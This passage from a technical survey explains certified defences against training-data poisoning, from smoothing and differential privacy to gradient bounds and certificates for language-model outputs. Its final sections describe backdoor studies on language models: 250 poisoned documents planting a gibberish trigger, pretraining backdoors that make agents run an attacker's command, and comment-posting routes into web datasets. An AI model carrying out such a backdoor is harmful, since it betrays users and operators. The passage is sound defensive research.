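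The developer can increase R by adding more noise, but pixel values run only from 0 to 1, and noise at σ = 1 destroys much of the picture. The certificates are therefore small, like the two-pixel guarantee mentioned earlier. Rose and Oprea later tested RAB on the digits 1 and 7 against backdoors that moved each poisoned image and the input by at most 1. Its certified accuracy was negligible once the attacker could poison more than 0.5% of the training set, about 65 images.

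The problem gets worse as the number of pixels grows. Changing each of d values by δ moves the data a distance of δ√d, so a certificate for a distance of 1 covers changes of at most 1/√d per value. That is 0.036 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and 0.0026 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. RAB has to treat the entire training set as a single input, so for CIFAR-10's training images d is about 154 million. An attacker who can alter all of these values exceeds the certificate by changing each one by more than about 0.00008, or a fiftieth of a brightness step.

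Better noise cannot fully solve this problem. *A Framework* cites two independent proofs that, when a certificate uses only the vote shares, the largest certifiable change to every value at once must shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√d. This happens even if the certified Euclidean distance stays the same, because the same distance allows less change per pixel as d grows. Limiting how many examples the attacker can alter and training on small samples avoids some of the difficulty, because most models then see few or no poisoned images.

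### Combining samples and noise

BagFlip, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2022, combines random sampling with noise. The developer trains each model on a random sample of the data, after replacing some of the sample's pixel values and labels with random ones. The attacker may alter a limited number of pixels in each of a limited number of training examples, as well as some pixels of the input at deployment. Even when a poisoned example enters a sample, the noise may hide the alteration.

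A limit on distance does not strengthen BagFlip's guarantee, because BagFlip counts altered pixels and an attacker who changes every pixel slightly has altered all of them. BagFlip also treats the label as another pixel, so with black-and-white images it cannot certify against changed labels when there are more than two classes.

Each of these methods needed its own proof. Rose and Oprea replaced the separate proofs with one calculation based on divergences, which measure how much two probability distributions differ. The most useful is the hockey-stick divergence. For any β of at least 1, let H(β) be the largest amount by which an event's probability under the poisoned data can exceed β times its probability under the clean data. It follows that

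p_B(D') ≤ β p_B(D) + H(β)

This holds for every β, so the developer can use the one that gives the lowest limit. Suppose the attacker moves the data by a distance of 1, the noise has σ = 1, and the rival starts with 5% of the vote. With β = 1, H is 0.383 and the limit on the rival's share is 43%. With β = 3.14, H is 0.102 and the limit falls to 26%. A similar inequality limits how far p_A can fall.

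To find H for a combination of samples and noise, Rose and Oprea group the possible samples by s, the number of poisoned examples they contain. If the attacker can move each example by at most ε_f, a sample with s poisoned examples has moved by at most ε_f√s. The developer calculates H_s(β), the divergence for that distance, and averages:

H(β) ≤ Σ Pr(s) × H_s(β), for s = 0, 1, …, k

With samples of 100, the sum has 101 terms instead of 50,000^100. In the bagging example with 50 replaced images, H(1) was 0.095 and the required margin was 0.19. Adding noise with σ = 0.5 and limiting each change to a distance of 1 lowers the required margin to about 0.13, even with β = 1 alone. If each image can move by 2, the margin rises to 0.18, which explains why the advantage over plain bagging almost disappeared at that distance in the MNIST experiments.

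The averaging can overstate the danger because it treats each model as if its predictions could depend on where in the dataset its examples came from. BagFlip's proof makes the same simplification, so its models may be safer than their certificates indicate.

The earlier methods correspond to particular choices within the framework:

| Method | Random samples? | Noise added | Limit on the attacker |
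|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld | No | Flipped labels | Number of labels |
| RAB | No | Normal noise in pixels | Total distance across the dataset |
| Jia and colleagues | Yes | None | Number of examples |
| BagFlip | Yes | Random pixel values and labels | Number of examples and of changes within each |

Rose and Oprea's method exactly reproduces the certificates of BagFlip and those of Jia and colleagues for replacements. It can also handle threat models that the earlier methods could not handle effectively, such as an attacker who changes a fixed number of images, each by a limited distance.

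The largest improvement in the experiments was against backdoors. On the digits 1 and 7, the combined method kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training images poisoned, far beyond the point where RAB failed. RAB has to cover all 260 poisoned images at once, a total distance of about 16 if each moves by 1, whereas a random sample of 100 images contains two poisoned ones on average. Even so, 45% is a modest guarantee for a task with two classes, because a classifier that always answered "1" would be immune to poisoning and right about half the time.

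Certifying against a backdoor requires more noise than certifying against poisoning without a trigger, because the altered test input goes to every model, while only some are trained on a poisoned image. Rose and Oprea set σ to 0.75 or 1 in their MNIST backdoor tests and to 0.5 in those without a trigger.

The best kind of noise depended on how the attacker's changes were measured. Noise from a normal distribution worked best when the limit was on Euclidean distance or on the largest change to any pixel. When the limit was on the sum of the changes in an image, uniform noise was competitive at poisoning rates below 1.2%, and Laplace noise, which produces more extreme values, was slightly better than normal noise at rates of 1.5% and above. Plain bagging was always more accurate than bagging with noise when the attacker's budget was zero.

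Adding noise to the labels was riskier than adding it to the images. Most of an image's content survives some noise, but the label is a single value and the model's only training target for that image. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks. On the digits 1 and 7, heavy noise in both images and labels extended the certificates to attacks on 3.5% of the training set, or about 455 images.

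Rose and Oprea say they do not yet understand how best to balance sampling against noise. They also analyse a hybrid, proposed by Saxena and colleagues in 2026, that needs less computation. It trains one model on each disjoint shard, which limits the effect of poisoned examples, and adds noise only to the input at deployment, which protects against small triggers. The developer can reuse the same few models for any number of certificates.

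### Denoising the training images

Noise protects the training data but makes them harder to learn from. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, tried to remove most of the noise before training. They used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by turning random noise into a picture step by step. Such a model can also produce a clean version of a moderately noisy picture. The developer adds noise to every training image, runs the diffusion model, trains a classifier on the results, and repeats the process to collect votes.

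The proof still holds after denoising because it covers anything the developer does after adding the noise. The certificate holds only if the total change to all the training images stays within a set limit and their labels are correct. It does not cover the data used to train the diffusion model.

Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 models on CIFAR-10. With an efficient training program, each model took 15 seconds on an A100 graphics processor, and the full set took 1.7 days. Clean accuracy ranged from 92% with the least noise to 58% with the most.

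The defence also reduced the success rates of seven clean-label attacks to between 0 and 16%. One of them, Bullseye Polytope, always succeeded against an undefended model that reused pretrained features. Light denoising cut its success rate to 4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%. A single training run was often enough to stop the attacks.

These test results are much better than the certificate guarantees. Suppose an attacker alters 500 CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, by 0.03 in each of their 3,072 colour values, a change too small to notice. Each image moves by about 1.7, and the dataset as a whole by about 37. With σ = 1, even a unanimous vote of 10,000 models would certify a distance of only about 3.2 at 99.9% confidence. For most realistic attacks, denoising is therefore a heuristic defence that has worked well so far, and a developer who trains only one model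 has no certificate for any attack.

### Poisoned data and certificates against evasion

Randomised smoothing against evasion certifies a single trained model's predictions against changes to the input. The certificate applies to the model as already trained, so it does not cover the effects of poisoned training data.

*How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2020) presents an attack designed to shrink these certificates. The attack alters the training images of one class, such as ships in CIFAR-10, by at most 0.03 per colour value and leaves the labels unchanged. It simulates the victim's training and uses optimisation to search for alterations that would move the boundary between classes closer to ordinary pictures of ships.

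With a common training method that adds noise to the images, the average certified distance for ships fell from 0.52 to 0.06. The share of ships that the smoothed model classified correctly with any certificate fell from about 86% to 27%. With two more advanced training methods, the average distance fell less, but still by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38 and from 0.50 to 0.27.

The attacker had to design the poison with the defence in mind. Poison designed for ordinary training reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on the target class from 93% to below 1%, but hardly affected models trained with noise. Mehra and colleagues' poison also worked when the victim used a different noise-based training method from the one they had assumed.

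A certificate against evasion remains valid even when the model has been poisoned. If the poisoned model's certificate for a picture covers a distance of 0.06, no smaller change to that picture will alter the model's answer, subject to the usual confidence level. The attack reduces the size of the guarantee and the number of correct answers that have one. It is also consistent with the certificates against poisoning described above, because Mehra and colleagues altered images throughout a class of 5,000, far more than those certificates allow on CIFAR-10. A developer who expects both kinds of attack needs a proof that covers changes to the training data and the input together, such as BagFlip's or Rose and Oprea's.

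## Certificates from limiting or tracking each example's influence

Voting ensembles and smoothing treat training as a black box, which the developer runs many times on different data before counting the answers. Other certificates depend on what happens during a training run. The developer either limits how much any one example can affect the model or works out the full range of models that an attacker's examples could have produced.

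### Differential privacy

Researchers devised differential privacy to protect the people whose records are in a dataset. If a hospital releases a model trained on its patients' records, nobody should be able to tell from the model whether a particular patient was among them. The developer adds randomness to training so that it is almost equally likely to produce any given model with or without that patient's record. The same limit applies to a poisoned example, since it is also a single record. For this reason, *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proposed differential privacy as a general defence.

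Let M(D) be the model that random training produces from the dataset D. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D' that differ by one example and any set S of models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D') ∈ S]

A smaller ε is a stricter limit. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so no single example can change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of about 1.105. The limit also applies to the probability of each answer, because S can be the set of all models that classify a certain photograph as a stop sign.

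An attacker who makes r changes can be treated as making them one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of answer c by at most e^ε and at least e^(−ε). After r changes, therefore,

e^(−rε) p_c(D) ≤ p_c(D') ≤ e^(rε) p_c(D)

Suppose that ε = 0.1 and that 60% of training runs produce a model that answers "stop", while 15% produce one that answers "speed limit". After six changes, "stop" still has at least 0.6 × e^(−0.6), or 32.9%, and "speed limit" has at most 0.15 × e^(0.6), or 27.3%. After seven, the limits are 29.8% and 30.2%, so the order could reverse. The certified radius is six. In general, the most common answer A is safe from its closest rival B if

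r < ln(p_A / p_B) / (2ε)

With ε = 1, the same vote would not withstand even one change. As with smoothing, the developer has to train many models to estimate the vote.

Ma and colleagues count each added, deleted or altered example as one change. Levine and Feizi count only additions and deletions, so an altered example counts as two changes.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is DP-SGD, which modifies ordinary gradient training in three ways. For each update, it includes each training example in the batch independently with a small probability γ. It then shortens any example's gradient that is longer than a fixed length C, which limits how much one example can change the parameters. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Finally, it sums the gradients and adds random noise with standard deviation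 σC, which makes the effect of any one example hard to distinguish from chance.

Because the noise follows a normal distribution, the guarantee is a slightly weaker one called (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the definition. These extra terms accumulate with each change. In the road-sign example, with δ = 0.00001, they total less than 0.0001 after six changes, so the radius is still six.

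Each update weakens the privacy guarantee, so training for longer increases ε or δ unless the developer adds more noise. More noise usually makes the model less accurate.

### Average damage and single predictions

Ma and colleagues proved a guarantee about the attacker's average success. They give each trained model a score, which is lower the closer the model comes to what the attacker wants. Let J(D) be the average score over the randomness in training on D. If the score is never negative, r changes cannot reduce the average below e^(−rε) J(D). This holds because the average depends only on the probabilities that the score exceeds each possible level, and the bound for r changes applies to each of these probabilities.

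The attacker must therefore change at least (ln τ)/ε examples to divide the average cost by τ. With ε = 0.1, halving the average cost takes at least seven changes, and reducing it to a tenth takes at least 24. By the same reasoning, ten changes at this ε could raise an average error rate of 5% to no more than 13.6%.

Like Steinhardt and colleagues' limit on average error, this guarantee does not protect any particular input. It also averages over all the models that random training might produce, so the one a developer deploys may perform worse than the guaranteed average.

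The δ term matters more for this guarantee because enough changes might reduce a positive average cost to zero when δ is positive, whereas no finite number can when δ is zero. For a cost between 0 and 1 whose average starts at 0.5, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the bound rules out reducing the average to zero with up to 85 changes and gives no protection from 86 onwards.

Ma and colleagues also attacked two kinds of differentially private learner. Their attacker knew the training data and the distribution of the noise, but not the noise values that training would draw. The attacks worked once the attacker could alter enough examples, but they did less damage than the theory allows, so either better attacks exist or the learners are more robust than has been proven.

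Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the Antidote*, used differential privacy to certify single predictions and reported guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones. However, the analysis appears to contain a mistake. If several poisoned examples land in the same batch, each can push the parameters by the full clipping length in the same direction, so the noise has to mask a larger total change. The 2023 calculation does not account for this, according to Saxena and colleagues (2026) in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*. The claimed improvement is therefore unreliable. Saxena and colleagues derived a corrected version of the calculation to compare with their own method.

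Their method uses more information about the training procedure than a single pair of ε and δ. The smallest δ that satisfies the definition for each ε gives a curve, which is the hockey-stick divergence described earlier, with β = e^ε. The developer calculates this curve for one update from how many poisoned examples the batch is likely to contain. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, γ was 128/50,000, so an attacker with 100 poisoned examples would have none in about 77% of batches. Software written for privacy research then combines the curves for thousands of updates.

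The calculation treats each mixture of additions and removals separately, so a budget of 100 changes requires 101 cases. This gives a larger certificate than a single calculation that covers every mixture at once. Saxena and colleagues show that their certificate for additions and removals is the best possible given only the vote and the noise.

They tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, an image network of about 11 million parameters, using σ = 3 and C = 1. They also found that, at these settings, an update behaves much as if it had no random batches and a noise level of σ/γ, here about 1,170. Over T updates, this gives an approximate radius of

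r ≈ (σ / (γ√T)) × ½ [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Eight passes through CIFAR-10 take about 3,125 updates, so the first factor is about 21. A vote of 60% to 15% would then withstand about 13 additions or removals, and a vote of 99% to 1% would withstand about 48. These are estimates, not certificates, but they show how small the budgets are compared with a dataset of 50,000 images. Training for four times as long would halve the budgets.

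The network learned from ImageNet before the private training, and the certificates do not cover poison in ImageNet. They can cover a small backdoor trigger if the developer also adds noise to each input at deployment, since the same software can combine that noise with the training noise.

### Abstract Gradient Training

A developer can also leave out the randomness and follow a single training run. Abstract Gradient Training (AGT), the method in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter during training. These limits must contain every model the attacker could have produced by that point. The two limits start out equal because the developer fixes the initial parameters.

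For each batch, the algorithm does the following:

1. It finds the lowest and highest gradient that each clean example could have, given that earlier poison may have moved the parameters anywhere within their limits.
2. It repeats the calculation for the case in which the attacker has also altered that example.
3. For each parameter, it picks the n examples whose alteration could make the most difference and includes their effect in the batch's average gradient.
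4. It updates the limits. If α is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and g_low and g_high are the limits on the average gradient, then

new lower limit = old lower limit − α × g_high

new upper limit = old upper limit − α × g_low

Ordinary training works unmodified if the attacker can change each example by only a limited amount, but if the attacker can insert anything, the developer must clip the gradients, because otherwise a single example could move a parameter any distance. After training, the developer calculates the range of scores that models within the parameter limits could give a new input. The answer is certified if the lowest possible score for the winning class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

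The limits are always valid, but they can become very wide. Consider a model with one parameter, θ, that learns the average of ten numbers. The clean average is 1, and the attacker may change one number by up to 1, so the average can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1. The loss is half the squared error, so the gradient is θ minus the average. If θ starts at 0 and α is 0.1, θ lies between 0.09 and 0.11 after one update.

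For the second update, AGT takes the lowest value of θ, 0.09, and subtracts 0.1 times the largest gradient, which occurs when θ is 0.11. The new lower limit is 0.09 − 0.1 × (0.11 − 0.9) = 0.169. But θ cannot be 0.09 and 0.11 at once, and the lowest value it can reach is 0.171. The error is small at first but grows with each update.

| Updates | Distance between AGT's limits | Distance between the values θ can really reach |
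|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 23.28 | 0.20 |

In a real network, other approximations widen the limits further. Step 3 computes the worst case separately for each parameter, although a real attacker has to choose one set of examples for all of them. Errors also grow from layer to layer, so deeper networks have wider limits. The researchers reduced this problem by calculating the range of each layer's output in two ways and keeping the tighter result.

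AGT can analyse an unmodified training procedure, but it often proves nothing useful unless developers use larger batches or fewer passes through the data than they normally would. A larger batch dilutes a fixed number of poisoned examples. AGT also works better when the model predicts a quantity or chooses between two classes than when it chooses among many.

The calculation itself is cheap, typically less than doubling the training time, and the developer trains and deploys only one model.

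### What Abstract Gradient Training has certified

The budget n in these experiments is the number of poisoned examples in each batch. A certificate for n = 100 covers any attacker with 100 poisoned examples in total, since no batch can contain more than that. It also covers an attacker with many more, as long as no batch receives more than 100.

The researchers trained small networks, typically with one hidden layer of 50 units, on records of household electricity use. The certified limit on the prediction error rose with the number of examples the attacker could alter, the distance each could be moved, and the size of the network. A higher learning rate made the model learn faster but also made the limits widen faster.

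The direct comparison with voting used MNIST digits, each first compressed to 32 numbers, and an attacker who could only flip labels. AGT certified more than Rosenfeld's label-noise method when there were few flips, but never more than Deep Partition Aggregation, which used 3,000 models.

In the medical experiment, a model classified retinal scans from the OCTMNIST dataset as normal or abnormal. The model had two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in an image, and a dense layer of 100 units. The researchers first trained it without scans of drusen, which are deposits under the retina. They then added these scans, treated them as possibly poisoned, and retrained only the dense layer, in batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed drusen.

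If the attacker could only flip labels, certified accuracy stayed above that of the original model until about 600 labels per batch were wrong, or 20% of the drusen scans. After that, the developer could no longer prove that the new scans had improved the model. If the attacker could instead change the images, moving each pixel by more than 0.02, the same happened at about 500 scans per batch. Certificates against backdoors were much weaker. Letting the attacker change each pixel of a test image by 0.009 pushed certified accuracy below 50%, even with no poisoned training data.

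The driving experiment used PilotNet, which predicts a steering angle from a camera image. Its four convolutional layers have between 24 and 64 filters each. The researchers trained it on five videos from a public self-driving dataset, then retrained its dense layers on a sixth video with difficult lighting, where the attacker could alter the recorded steering angles. In one test, the attacker could alter up to 300 angles per batch by at most 0.01 each. Retraining improved predictions on the new video. The certified error grew with the number of altered angles, and grew much faster when the attacker could change each angle by a larger amount.

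In both experiments, the certificates cover only the data used for retraining, and not the earlier scans or videos.

### Removal requests and private predictions

The parameter limits are also useful when there is no attacker. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to unlearning and privacy. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model, for instance because a patient has withdrawn consent. Retraining without those examples is the surest way to do this, but it takes a lot of computation for large models. If the limits contain every model that training could produce after removing up to n examples, and all those models give the same answer to an input, the developer knows that retraining would not change that answer.

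Ma and colleagues derived robustness from a private learner, whereas Sosnin and colleagues first prove that a prediction is robust and then use the proof to make it private. A service can protect its training data by adding noise to each answer, usually enough for the worst possible dataset. Less noise is enough if changing a few examples in the actual dataset could not alter the answer. But the noise level itself could reveal something about the data, so Sosnin and colleagues set it using smooth sensitivity, an established measure that also accounts for how stable the answer would be on similar datasets.

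The 2025 paper also replaces some of the interval arithmetic with mixed-integer programming, a form of optimisation in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. This gives tighter limits but takes more computation.

### Exact worst cases

AGT is sound but incomplete, so when it fails to certify a prediction, the developer cannot tell whether an attack exists or the limits are too wide. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes this uncertainty for very small models by writing the whole training run as a single optimisation problem.

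Each training example has a variable that equals 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 otherwise, and at most n of these variables may equal 1. Further variables represent the altered examples, the gradients and the parameters after every update. Equations relate all these variables exactly as the training algorithm does. The solver looks for the values that cause the most errors on a test set.

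While it runs, the solver tracks L, the damage done by the best attack it has found, and U, a proven limit on the damage any attack can do. The worst-case damage, W, lies between them (L ≤ W ≤ U). When L and U are equal, the developer knows W and has an attack that achieves it, so the method is complete as well as sound, given enough time. If the solver runs out of time, U is still a valid certificate, though it may overestimate W.

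The proof applies to one random seed and one fixed order of the data, and each poisoned example must take the same place in the order as the example it replaces. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the seed and the order in advance.

All the models in the experiments had a single linear layer. The table shows the three datasets.

| Dataset | Training examples | Inputs to the model | Task |
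|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 80 | 4 | Tell two species of flower apart |
| Diabetes | 320 | 10 | Predict how far the disease has progressed |
| Halfmoons | 100 | 9 | Separate two artificial groups of points |

The solver had an hour for each problem. On Halfmoons, it proved that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker could flip five labels or fewer. With six or more flips, it still produced valid certificates. The number of ways to choose which of the 100 labels to flip rises from about 75 million for five flips to 1.2 billion for six, although the solver can usually rule out large groups without checking each one.

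On the diabetes data, the solver found the best way for an attacker to disrupt training by altering 50 of the values the model had to predict. The attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

The gain over older, incomplete methods was large in these experiments. Those methods, including AGT, certified 0% accuracy in every setting, partly because the datasets were so small. Sosnin and colleagues call their method a proof of concept. Researchers can use it to see what the best attacks look like and where a faster certificate is too pessimistic, but it cannot yet certify the training of even a modest neural network.

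### Very wide networks and decision trees

Another way to obtain exact results is to analyse a simpler model that behaves like the real one. As a neural network's layers become wider, each parameter changes less during training. In the limit of infinite width, the trained network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples using a fixed measure of similarity, here called the neural tangent kernel. Because this measure does not change during training, the effect of altered data is much easier to calculate.

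As Rose and Oprea describe, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025) and Gosch and colleagues (2026) used this kernel to certify graph neural networks, which classify items using the links between them. For example, a graph network might sort scientific papers into subjects using their text and citations. The certificates cover poisoned data, backdoors and flipped labels.

Sosnin and colleagues point out that the kernel's certificates for flipped labels are exact only in the limit of infinite width. Real networks have finite width, so the guarantee applies to them only to the extent that they behave like the kernel. EnsembleCert, the method described earlier that also certifies the base models in a vote, has a similar restriction.

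Decision trees don't need this approximation. A tree sorts an input by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above 140, and the learning algorithm chooses each question by how well it separates the training examples. Drews and colleagues (2020), cited by Rose and Oprea, certified trees with abstract interpretation, the general technique behind AGT. Abstract interpretation replaces each exact value with a set that must contain it, then does the calculation on those sets.

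Suppose that 40 of the 50 patients who answer "yes" are labelled ill, and the attacker may have changed up to three of the 50 labels. The clean data then had between 37 and 43 patients labelled ill, so "ill" was the majority label in every case. The proof must also cover the possibility that the changed labels could have led the algorithm to choose a different question. It is valid only if the developer builds the tree with the particular learning algorithm it covers.

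### How the methods compare

| Method | What it certifies | Changes to training | Largest model described above |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | Average damage, or the most common answer of many models | Clipping, noise and many training runs | ResNet-18, about 11 million parameters |
| Abstract Gradient Training | One model's predictions, accuracy or average error | Clipping if examples can be arbitrary; often larger batches and fewer passes | PilotNet, with only the dense layers retrained |
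| Mixed-integer programming | The exact worst case for one training run | Fixed seed and data order | One linear layer with 10 inputs |
| Neural tangent kernel | Predictions of an idealised graph network | The real network must be wide enough to resemble the ideal one | Infinitely wide network |
| Abstract interpretation of trees | Predictions of a decision tree | The algorithm must match the proof | Decision tree |

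DP-SGD handles the largest networks because its proof depends only on the clipping length, the noise and the chance that a batch contains poison, not on what happens inside the network. The proof must therefore cover a network that reacts to a few poisoned examples in the worst possible way, so DP-SGD can certify only small poisoning budgets. AGT and mixed-integer programming use the actual model and data, so they can show when a particular model is harder to poison, but the calculation becomes more difficult with every layer and update.

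Sosnin and colleagues (2025) suggest combining AGT with voting. AGT could then certify the base models, as EnsembleCert does against label flips. One obstacle is that AGT works best with large batches, while voting leaves each model with little data. The retinal-scan experiment used 6,000 images per batch, but splitting CIFAR-10 into 50 shards leaves 1,000 images in each.

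## Certificates for language models

Most of the certificates described so far are for classifiers trained on tens of thousands of examples. Large language models train on far more data, and they write answers instead of choosing from a list. Developers build them in two stages, and an attacker can poison the data used in either. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, most of it copied from the web. During post-training, which includes fine-tuning, developers use smaller datasets to adapt the model for purposes such as following instructions or refusing dangerous requests.

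### A near-constant number of documents

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned pretraining data as a percentage of the whole, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens.

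The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by random tokens, so a successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

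The larger models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text, but larger models also need fewer examples to learn, which may have offset the dilution. The clean text probably did little to counteract the backdoor, since it contained no examples of how to respond to the trigger.

A developer who measures poisoning as a percentage of the training data could badly misjudge this threat. Poisoning 0.1% of 260 billion tokens would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study, and that number would grow with the dataset. If 250 documents are enough at any dataset size, a larger dataset makes the attack easier, because it draws on more sources where an attacker could plant them. A certificate can state its budget as a percentage, but the developer has to convert it to a count before comparing it with this kind of attack.

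The percentage of poisoned data remains the better measure for attacks on a model's overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on data with varying shares of corrupted text and found that the damage to their predictions of clean text grew roughly as a power of that share.

### What the study left open

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic post-training. In a separate experiment, they trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They also did not establish whether more complicated behaviour would require more poisoned data.

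Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed both questions. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then post-trained them on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. It survived post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. The largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts with one type of trigger, but on only 10.5% with another.

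The researchers tested smaller amounts of poison only with the weaker trigger. With 2,500 documents, the success rate in a single training run was 1.4%. So a backdoor can survive clean post-training, but 250 documents may not be enough to implant behaviour more complex than gibberish.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make models favour one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the poison's effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

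Graf and colleagues also simulated posting comments on public web pages to estimate how often the text would reach a pretraining dataset. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters. Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to post on nearly 200,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset. The researchers consider this feasible with automation. Some developers have another model rewrite their training text. In the researchers' tests, this removed gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims.

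### Why a classifier's certificate does not carry over

A language model writes one token at a time, and each choice depends on the text so far. Developers could treat each choice as a classification problem, with one class for each of the around 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and let an ensemble vote as in Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). But a certificate for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same. If poisoning changes the third token, the ensemble's vote on the tenth is based on different text, and the certificate no longer applies.

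Many differently worded answers are equally harmless. For example, a reader could safely follow either "Clean the worktop with diluted bleach" or "Use diluted bleach on the worktop". A certificate that treats every change of wording as a successful attack would often fail when nobody is in danger. It matters more whether an attacker could make the model recommend mixing the bleach with ammonia, which produces a toxic gas.

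In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees. Let F(D, x) be the text that an ensemble trained on dataset D generates in response to prompt x, and let k be the budget, the maximum number of training examples an attacker can insert or delete.

- Stability means that no attack within the budget changes any of the first L tokens. For every D' within k changes of D, the first L tokens of F(D', x) and F(D, x) are the same.
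- Validity means that no attack within the budget can produce a named harmful output h. For every D' within k changes of D, F(D', x) ≠ h.

A developer can certify the stability of a passage one token at a time. If no attack within the budget can change the first token, the models always vote on the second given the same preceding text, and so on. The certified radius of the passage is therefore the smallest radius among its tokens. If four successive tokens have certified radii of 8, 6, 3 and 7, the first two are safe from up to six changes to the training data, but all four together are safe from only three.

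To check validity, the developer supplies the beginning of the harmful phrase and tests whether an attacker could make the next harmful token win the vote. An attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win the vote for every token, so blocking one would be enough. In their experiments, Ghitu and Wicker use a stricter test that requires the next harmful token to lose at each position, assuming the model has already written the first part of the harmful response.

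A validity certificate protects only against outputs that the developer has listed. If the list contains only "mix bleach with ammonia", the certificate does not cover "add ammonia to the bleach".

### Targeted Partition Aggregation

Ghitu and Wicker's Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA) trains models on disjoint shards, as DPA does, and calculates how many votes an attacker would have to change to make a particular output win. The attacker changes the fewest votes by taking them from whichever rival is currently in the lead and giving them to that output.

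Suppose a bank's assistant consists of 20 models that vote on which software tool to use when a customer asks about their account. The harmful choice is "send money", and it loses all ties.

| Votes switched | Check balance | List payments | Find branch | Send money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

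"Send money" needs six switched votes to win, so no five changes to the training data can make the assistant choose it. Stability, meaning that the original choice still wins, is guaranteed against one change at most, because two switched votes would make "list payments" the winner.

Comparing "send money" only with the leader, "check balance", would underestimate how many votes the attacker must change. Switching four votes from "check balance" to "send money" would tie them at five each, but "list payments" would still have seven. TPA gives a larger guarantee because it takes every rival into account.

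The table counts only the votes that the attacker switches. The paper's printed formula also counts the votes that the target had at the start, so it can overstate the radius when some models already favour the harmful output. It is unclear whether the experiments used the formula as printed. If they did, some of the validity figures below are too high.

### Certifying an agent's choice of tool

The largest experiment tested whether poisoning could make an agent call the wrong tool. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each shard. They counted every valid tool call other than the ensemble's output as harmful, which made the task close to ordinary classification.

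The median radius was 249, just below the maximum of 250 for 500 shards. Ghitu and Wicker define the radius as the smallest number of changes with which an attack might succeed, so a radius of 249 guarantees safety against 248 changes, or about 0.5% of the training data. Since a replacement counts as two changes, the guarantee covers 124 arbitrary replacements.

The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. At least half of the test cases had a radius of 249 or more, so at least 17% of cases were both correct and protected to that radius. The real share is probably larger, but it can't be calculated from the accuracy and median radius alone.

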